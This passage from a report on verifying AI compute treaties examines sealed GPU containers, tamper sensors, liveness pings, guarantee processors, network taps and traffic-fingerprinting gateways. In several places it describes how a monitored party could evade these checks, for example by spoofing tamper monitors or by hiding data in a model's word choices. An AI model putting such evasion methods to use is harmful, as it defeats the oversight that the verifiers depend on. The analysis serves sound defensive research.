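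The panel may also help against a more capable attacker. Staat and colleagues assumed that nobody could predict how tampering would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues argue that a determined attacker could build a copy of the computer, learn the effect of the needle and transmit a signal that cancels it. A state that owns many identical racks would be well placed to do this. If the panel keeps changing its settings unpredictably, the attacker doesn't know which signal to send. In the researchers' calculations, the system missed fewer than 10 percent of needles at the best frequencies when the attacker sent an average correction. The settings must stay secret from the Prover, who owns the container, so the panel's controller would need its own protective cover.

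### A closed container checked from a distance

In both experiments, the Verifier would have to trust a device inside the enclosure to raise the alarm. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, found a way to avoid this. They designed it mainly for nuclear warheads in storage but also suggested using it for data centers.

Researchers filled a 6-metre steel container with empty steel drums and installed 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors. Each mirror can turn to 200 positions, and each combination of positions changes how radio waves travel through the container. Before leaving, the Verifier picks a secret list of random combinations and records the radio response to each. Later it sends the Prover one combination at a time. The Prover has to turn the mirrors, measure the response and send it back quickly. If something in the container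 has moved, the response no longer matches the Verifier's record.

The Verifier uses each combination only once, so the Prover can't replay an old answer. The Verifier can also mix in combinations that are not on its list. It can't check the answers to those, but the Prover doesn't know which combinations are on the list, so it has to answer all of them honestly.

Over four weeks, the responses from the undisturbed container stayed consistent enough to reveal small changes. Moving one drum by about 1 millimetre shifted the average response more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. Moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

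Each measurement takes 0.4 seconds. To ask one checkable question a minute for a year, the Verifier would need to collect 525,600 recorded responses, which would take about 58 hours. It would also need an alarm threshold higher than three standard deviations. If the normal variation follows a bell curve, about one answer in 740 from an untampered enclosure would exceed that limit, causing about 710 false alarms a year.

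The Prover could also measure millions of combinations itself and train an AI model to predict the rest. Tobisch and colleagues tried this with up to 1.28 million measurements and could not fool the system with 16 or more mirrors. They estimated that about 3 million measurements would defeat 16 mirrors, and that 11 million, or about eight weeks of continuous measuring, would defeat 20. The Prover could make about 79 million measurements in a year. If the trend from 16 to 20 mirrors continued, the container would need about 29 mirrors to resist a year of measuring, and more if the Prover had a better model.

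### From the laboratory to a truck

Tobisch and colleagues suggest that inspectors could prepare a container at one site before the Prover installs it at another. But their container stayed indoors, and nobody disturbed it during the measurements. A truck ride could easily shift a cable or a coolant hose by more than a millimetre. Temperature matters too, since a 6-metre steel container grows by about a millimetre when it warms by 14 degrees Celsius.

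The radio monitor in the server has the same gap. Staat and colleagues say their test did not cover the temperatures, humidity, vibration and mechanical shocks of a supply chain. The desktop experiment did not involve transport either. A cover on a single circuit board is stiffer, so vibration might matter less, but cold could change the cover's electrical properties. If that change registered as tampering and the device deleted its keys, an honest Prover would have to turn back before the container reached its site.

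The Prover could take a new radio reference on arrival, but the Verifier would not be there, and the Prover might already have altered the contents in transit. A battery-powered monitor could instead keep measuring during the journey and update its reference gradually. Staat and colleagues consider gradual updating for slow ageing, but say researchers would first have to study the attacks it might allow. For example, the Prover might alter the contents in steps small enough for the updates to absorb. A useful first experiment would be to measure a container of running servers, drive it over rough roads for a week and measure it again.

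None of these experiments used AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists using seals and cameras to make installed AI chips tamper-evident as future research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips as one of several proposed solutions.

### Pings and independent keys

Once the container is running, the Verifier can every few seconds send each important device a nonce to sign, which Harack and colleagues call a liveness ping. A device that has lost its power or its key can't answer, so the Prover has very little time to alter a device without the Verifier noticing.

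A Prover with a copied key could answer these pings from anywhere, so Harack and colleagues want several roots of trust. If the Prover needed four keys and had an independent 20 percent chance of secretly copying each one, its chance of getting them all would be 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600.

The keys in the rack's 72 GPUs would not provide that independence, because one flaw in their shared design could expose them all. Four different kinds of key would be better, such as a GPU key from the manufacturer, a gateway key that both sides generate in the facility, a key in a simple tamper monitor from another supplier, and a key derived from a cover.

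Networks can fail without any tampering, so the parties need to decide how long a container can be disconnected before it must be brought in for reinspection. If each of 100 containers lost its connection for more than a minute four times a year, a one-minute limit would cause 400 reinspections a year, or more than one a day. A limit of several hours would avoid most of these, but could give the Prover time to open a container.

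Batteries would ease this problem by keeping the tamper monitor recording while the network was down. The monitor could then send a signed log when the connection returned, so the Verifier could accept a longer silence. The same log could cover the drive from the facility, when the container might have no connection. If the monitor lost power, that would be much more serious. Staat and colleagues would treat even a temporary power loss as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

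The return rule also creates a military risk. The Verifier could disrupt the Prover's network and so force many containers out of hiding at once, perhaps just before an attack. The Prover would probably insist on bringing them in a few at a time, even though the last ones would then go unchecked for longer.

### How the evidence could reveal the location

Tamper sensors could reveal the container's location even if the Verifier never set off a tremor. Temperature readings follow the local weather and the time of day. The interior's radio response drifts with temperature and humidity, so it may also reveal something about the climate outside. The timing of the ping replies could also help locate the container.

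The Prover can fairly easily stop the ping delay from depending on distance by having its network release every reply exactly two seconds after the ping arrives. A random delay would be less effective, because the Verifier could collect thousands of replies and look at the fastest.

For the sensors, Harack and colleagues suggest blurring the exact timing of events inside the container, in addition to shielding, coarser readings and software that the Prover has inspected. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler signal for AI chips in general, in which each device regularly reports "all OK" and someone investigates if the message doesn't arrive. The message reveals almost nothing about the surroundings, but the Verifier has to trust the device that sends it.

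By contrast, the mirror system doesn't require the Verifier to trust a device inside the enclosure, but it gives the Verifier 100 measurements with every answer. The parties could instead send those measurements to a neutral data center under joint oversight, where software would compare them with the Verifier's record and release only a pass or a fail.

Fast alarms make it harder to keep the container's location secret. Suppose the Verifier set off a tremor strong enough to trip the tamper monitor, which then deleted its key and stopped answering pings within three seconds. From the speed of seismic waves, the Verifier could work out the container's distance from the tremor to within about 15 kilometres. If the container reported only once an hour, the uncertainty would be 18,000 kilometres, and the Verifier would learn almost nothing about its location. But the Verifier might also have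 to wait an hour to learn of a real break-in.

### When chips fail

AI chips often develop faults or stop working, as Harack and colleagues note, so a missing reply is not reliable evidence of tampering. The number of failures in a rack depends on the GPU model, the cooling and the workload. The table uses three assumed yearly failure rates and treats failures as independent.

| Assumed yearly failure rate | Average failures among 72 GPUs | Chance of no failures | Failures to plan for, to be at least 95% sure of lasting the year |
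|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 23% | 4 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.5% | 7 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 0.05% | 12 |

Even at the lowest rate, most containers would have a dead GPU within a year. The Prover could leave it in place and rely on spare capacity. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in a rack like Nvidia's, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in a grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. At a 5 percent failure rate, the Prover would have to plan its work around 65 GPUs. About 13 would fail over four years without repairs.

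The Verifier would want proof that a silent GPU was really off, since the Prover might be using it for forbidden work. Harack and colleagues suggest that the surrounding hardware could show this. A power meter on each tray would be one way. Spare GPUs would not help if a coolant pump or the gateway failed, so those parts would need their own backups, examined and sealed with the rest.

At an ordinary data center, an inspector could watch the Prover's technicians replace the chip, but watching the same repair at a container's secret location would reveal that location. The Prover could drive the inspector there in a windowless vehicle, but the length of the trip would show roughly how far away the container is. Bringing the container to a temporary meeting place would be safer, although the engineers would need to secure that place and bring trusted tools and spares.

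The third option is to return the rack to the hardware verification facility. Suppose a $3 million rack lasts four years and each return takes it out of service for ten days. At a 5 percent failure rate, returning it after every failure would waste about $74,000 of its value a year. Keeping seven GPUs in reserve would cost about $73,000 a year, plus about $20,000 for one annual visit to replace the failed ones.

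Returning every time is slightly cheaper, but it would require between three and four trips a year instead of one, and each trip gives the Verifier a chance to follow the container home. A military Prover would therefore probably prefer spare capacity and a yearly visit. It could also lower the cost by using the reserve GPUs for less important work until it needed them.

At the facility, the replacement GPU should come from the jointly sealed spares. The dead GPU might still hold the Prover's data, and the Prover might repair it for secret use, so both sides have a reason to destroy it together. The engineers then take new photographs and a new radio reference. Staat and colleagues count the ability to open and reseal the enclosure as an advantage of radio monitoring over a protective mesh, which nobody can open and seal again.

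### Which events void the inventory

Before the first container left, the parties would have to agree on rules for other events as well as the limit on lost contact. The rules in the table below are inferences from the weaknesses of each kind of evidence. "Suspended" means the Verifier stops relying on the inventory until someone explains the event, and "void" means the engineers have to examine the contents again.

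| Event | Status of the inventory |
|---|---|
| A GPU stops replying and draws no power | Valid, with the GPU listed as off |
| Both sides approve a firmware update | Valid, once the device reports the new hash |
| Contact fails briefly, and a complete signed log follows | Valid |
| Contact fails for longer than the limit | Suspended until reinspection |
| The radio response changes and does not recover | Suspended until reinspection |
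| The tamper monitor loses power | Void |
| A cover key stops working | Void for that device, or for the whole container if it is the gateway |
| A seal does not match its photograph | Void |
| Someone opens the container without the other side present | Void |
| Someone has copied the gateway's key | Void |

An inventory can become void without the Prover cheating, since a battery can fail or a forklift can tear a seal. But a void inventory can cast doubt on earlier reports as well as later ones. If an engineer finds a broken seal in December and the last inspection was in January, the seal alone can't show whether it broke the day before or eleven months earlier. The radio readings and the signed log might narrow down the date if the monitor that produced them was still intact.

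## Designs that require less of the inventory

A container's inventory would take days to establish, and a broken seal or dead battery could void it. Verification would take less work if fewer parts had to behave as claimed. Several researchers have designed verification systems in which the AI chips, the hardest parts to examine, could be faulty or even deliberately compromised without invalidating the evidence.

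These designs differ in what they rely on instead of a full inventory. One proposal puts a small processor that both sides trust next to each AI chip. Others are based on the view that two rival governments will not trust the same processor, so they rely on glass fibre, guards and separate machines that check each other. Each design still needs part of the inventory, and most are meant for a monitored building.

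### A small trusted processor beside the AI chip

Petrie and Aarne call their proposal flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A guarantee processor monitors an AI chip, checks that its work follows agreed rules and signs a certificate saying so, without revealing the work. A secure enclosure protects the processor and chip against physical tampering. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can change the rules later if enough of the agreed stakeholders approve.

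The version that requires least of the AI chip adds an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions to reach the chip. The guarantee processor uses the interlock to read or stop the traffic. Petrie and Aarne say this design can treat the AI chip as a black box. Even if a GPU contained a hardware trojan, the guarantee processor would still be able to read what went in and what came out. It could not observe everything the GPU did in between, so they would like it to be powerful enough to repeat some of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing blocks, and they suggest a processor that could double-check the work of one.

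The interlock could also make it less important to check the wiring. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor then creates a new key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved devices. If the Prover had hidden an extra cable to an unlisted GPU, that GPU would receive data it couldn't read. But because each sender uses one key for all its recipients, an attacker who broke into one recipient could read or imitate the traffic of every device that had sent it a key.

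Encryption costs computing power, and the cost depends on where the enclosure's boundary lies. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and its links to other GPUs carry up to 900 gigabytes a second. Encrypting all of that traffic would take

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent, and encrypting only the traffic to the wider network about 0.5 percent. The cheapest choice is therefore to put the whole rack inside one enclosure and encrypt only what leaves it. But then the fans, pumps and power supplies are inside the boundary too, and the engineers have to search them.

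The engineers would also have to examine the guarantee processor closely, since every certificate depends on it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing scans of randomly selected chips against it. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to check. Engineers can also arrange the same function in many ways, so someone hiding a trojan at the factory would not know which circuits to attack. The parties could also install processors from three manufacturers and accept the output that the majority agree on, although one compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the AI chip.

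Of the five inventory claims, flexHEG mainly relaxes the one about the GPUs' integrity and, to some extent, those about their exact identity and wiring. It still needs the completeness claim, because a GPU without an interlock could do anything. It also still needs the claim about time, because a Prover that removed the interlock before sealing would evade the whole system.

This design best suits an unguarded container because it relies on an enclosure instead of guards. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures are enough to verify past work, partly because a cheater would probably struggle to open a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed. That argument is weaker for a container, where the Prover could spend months alone with 72 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne also doubt that the best current enclosures would stop a state.

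For promises about future work, one proposal would have the enclosure permanently disable the AI chip when someone breaks in, for example by discharging capacitors through it. In a container, one false alarm could then destroy a $3 million rack.

Timing is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the system into all the leading AI chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI. Adding the system to existing hardware would be faster. For example, a new network adapter could serve as the interlock, and Amazon already replaces the standard adapters in its version of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. But these adapters connect the rack to the wider network and do not carry the traffic between its GPUs, so the whole rack would become the black box unless the adapter also read the GPUs'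 memory directly.

### Why Cankaya gives up on shared processors

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. He cites the difficulty of detecting altered dopants and the arms control record on trusted electronics. He adds that even a device that only monitors an optical fibre needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. Securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years, even when only one government must be satisfied.

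In his system, each side trusts its own processors and checks the other's. The Verifier installs network taps, which copy the traffic between the Prover's servers and the outside world and calculate hashes of it. The Prover keeps the original data in case the Verifier later asks to audit a sample. The danger for the Prover is that a tap made by a hostile government handles confidential data and has a line to that government. Cankaya deals with the outgoing line in four steps:

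1. The tap sends out hashes and nothing else. It doesn't add the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a secret message. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
2. A fibre splitter gives the Prover an identical copy of the tap's output. The Prover calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so any extra or altered bit shows up.
3. A secret could still hide in the colour or timing of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a gateway that the Prover built, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light. The gateway sends the hashes in batches or at random moments.
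4. The Prover's gateway might alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the Verifier's tap, which compares it with what it sent.

The splitters are the parts both sides have to trust. The simplest kind is made by fusing the glass cores of fibres together, and an engineer can check it under a microscope. Cankaya wants such parts to be easy to swap, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at a moment's notice. The two sides would also inspect the one-way links. Each link would have a laser but no detector at the sending end, and a detector but no laser at the receiving end.

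Audits would take place in a separate room inside the Prover's facility. At least three computer clusters would examine the same data, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, and a result would leave only if all the clusters produced it. To repeat a large AI calculation, a small trusted computer would send an ordinary GPU the inputs but not the answer the Prover had claimed, so a compromised GPU could not simply return that answer.

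The audit room might need only three racks, so it would be easier to guard than a data center. But it would need stricter guarding, because the Verifier's machines inside it would handle the Prover's models and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, might eventually replace the room. They are still slow, and in one demonstration he cites, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one GPU.

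### What the guards have to do

Under this system, the engineers could skip the search for trojans inside the GPUs. They could also rely less on identity checks. Repeating a calculation exactly requires knowing which GPU model first performed it, so a false declaration of the model would tend to produce a mismatch. Much of the wiring inside a pod would also matter less, because the taps cover the route by which results leave.

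Cankaya's design still relies on people to establish that nothing bypasses the taps. The parties would continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the taps' cables and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also check a random sample of taps and audit computers to determine whether each came from the Prover, the Verifier or someone else. Verifying the origin of these devices is a narrower task than verifying the full inventory, but the Verifier still needs it done because the Prover could replace a genuine tap with a copy.

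Setting up the system is the stage most like a joint inventory, but Cankaya treats secure setup as out of scope and begins with a system that is already running. He lists how to install the taps and supply them with electricity as open questions. The electricity supply is a problem because power lines are, in his view, one of the fastest routes for smuggling data past a tap.

Cankaya doesn't expect anyone to solve tamper detection soon, if ever, against a highly capable attacker with no guards nearby. His system would therefore not work unchanged in a secret container, because the Prover would be alone with the Verifier's tap and could try to make it produce hashes of invented traffic. To prevent this, the parties would have to put the tap under a protective cover with its own key. They would then depend on the kind of device he is unwilling to use as the only defence.

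Audits would also be harder. The Verifier's staff could not guard an audit room at a secret location, so the Prover would have to carry its records to a joint site. Confidential data would then leave the monitored facility. The records could be large. If each of 72 GPUs produced 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and each token were sent in its own 200-byte package, the rack would send out about 2.5 terabytes a day. Putting many tokens in each package would reduce this considerably.

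One reader of the draft also objected that the two sides would at least need a chip-tracking system they both trust, because a government working with its own companies could build data centers the Verifier didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem was very important and came before his own, but considered it out of scope and thought the solutions would be more political than technical. The objection shows that the parties need a trusted count of processors, but not that they need a jointly trusted processor.

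Three clusters offer little protection if all three have the same flaw. Cankaya accepts this and would require independent suppliers, with as little shared code and design as possible. That may be hard for powerful computers, since so few companies make advanced chips. His small trusted computers do simpler jobs, such as comparing bits, so the parties would have more suppliers to choose from.

### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

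A tap that hashes traffic can't detect hidden messages in it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) concentrate on that problem in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They would put a gateway on every line between a data center and the outside world to hash the contents of the traffic and clean the packets, the small units in which networks send data.

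A Prover could smuggle out information in the packet header fields that a sender can fill in fairly freely. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, which the two sides generate jointly so that neither can choose them, much as they would draw parts at random in the hardware verification facility. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

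This boundary depends very little on what hardware is inside it. Cankaya and colleagues say that the gateway aims to stop a hidden workload's results from getting out, but does not directly prevent the workload itself. A Prover could install undeclared GPUs, or GPUs with trojans, and gain little if it could never retrieve what they produced. However, the search for other ways out has to be extremely thorough. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from Cankaya's institute, MIRI, says that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. The design can therefore tolerate a less complete inventory of processors, but depends heavily on finding all radios and unlisted cables.

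Some information would still escape through the gateway. An AI model can often give several acceptable answers, and a Prover could encode a message in its choice among them. Even if the Verifier repeats the calculations, small rounding differences would let the Prover hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data center with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. The Prover could also fake hardware failures and encode information in the moment when an answer breaks off, but the researchers estimate that this would leak only about a kilobit a day.

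A single container is much smaller. At the same rates, a rack of 72 GPUs could leak about 14 kilobits a second through the choice of words in its output, and copying the one-terabyte model would take nearly 18 years. But that rate is enough to send about 450 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, so a hidden model could send out a steady stream of forbidden answers. That might be a serious violation of an agreement about how states use AI. Cankaya and colleagues expect leaks through word choice to shrink if developers make AI calculations exactly repeatable. For leaks that bypass the gateway, such as radio signals, Cankaya thinks aiming for less than a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than aiming for zero.

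A Prover could also train a forbidden model on hidden processors, save it on a drive inside the container, and then break the seal and take the drive out. The gateway would have recorded nothing suspicious. The Verifier would learn of the break-in, but the Prover would already have the model. Inspectors could stop anyone from leaving a guarded data center with a drive, but nobody could do that at a secret container. The engineers would therefore again have to rule out hidden processors before sealing it, and fingerprinting would save them much less work than it would in a guarded data center.

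Nobody has yet built and tested the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while they expect a typical line at the edge of a data center to carry 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at that higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. They assume there would be physical monitoring to make the gateway the only way out, but they do not design it.

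### A data center designed to stop thieves

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built facility for running finished AI models and protecting them from the most advanced state attackers. The design is meant to meet Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

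RAND would divide the facility into parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow only one way. Engineers would keep features to a minimum and use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says builders could use proven technologies today.

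A few months earlier, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, had made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. The AI data center they describe has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible, and it would tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding security controls to general-purpose equipment has limited benefits, which is a reason to remove features instead.

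Several of these choices would suit a sealed container. With fixed software, the engineers would have one set of firmware hashes to record, and a rack with fewer ports and functions would take less time to search. A container that nobody enters and that can tolerate delays in receiving data would also be easier to hide.

But RAND's design is meant to stop a foreign government from stealing from the owner, while in a treaty the Verifier's main worry is the owner. The owner controls who enters the building, so restricted access reassures the Prover but gives the Verifier no assurance. A mathematical proof about a circuit's design also doesn't show that the chip in the rack follows that design. The Verifier would still have to check all five inventory claims, although configuration would be easier to check. In an unguarded container, the design would help protect the Prover's models without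 giving the Verifier any evidence of compliance.

### How far apart the positions are

Petrie and Aarne are closer to Cankaya and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with a vote among them, resemble a set of rival machines that check each other. The two groups still disagree about whether two governments could ever both trust a particular processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single check during design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

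Whether two governments could come to trust a jointly designed processor probably depends on what it has to do. A processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power might need about a billion transistors. These would cover around 200 square millimetres at the density of the 40 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues photographed, assuming that chip had about six transistors per cell. One microscope would need more than a year to photograph a single copy. A chip that only calculates and compares hashes could probably be as small as the ones they tested. The two governments might therefore come to trust a simple gateway chip, but Cankaya's pessimism seems justified for a processor that can check an AI chip's work.

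The sealed container leaves fewer options because cross-checking only works if each side's device stays under that side's control or under guard, and the container offers neither. Its designers would have to rely on an enclosure, as in flexHEG, and accept the doubts about whether any enclosure can withstand an attack by a state. They could still put splitters and separate processors inside it, so that the Prover would have to defeat more than one device.

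| Design | What has to work as claimed | Claims it relaxes | Claims that remain | In a moved, unguarded container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Guarantee processor, interlock and enclosure | Integrity of the GPUs; partly their identity and configuration | Completeness; time; integrity of the guarantee processor | Possible, if the enclosure can withstand a state |
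| Cross-checked network taps | Splitters, each side's own processors, and guards | Integrity of the GPUs; much of their identity and configuration | Completeness; origin and wiring of the taps; time | Not without a protective cover in place of guards |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Splitters, each side's own processors, and a boundary with no other exit | Identity and integrity of the GPUs; completeness for processors | Completeness for radios and cables; configuration of outside lines; time | Only partly, because the Prover can open the door and remove a drive |
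| Secure inference data center | Purpose-built parts, data diodes and the owner's control of access | None, though configuration is easier to check | All five | Protects the Prover's models but gives the Verifier no evidence |
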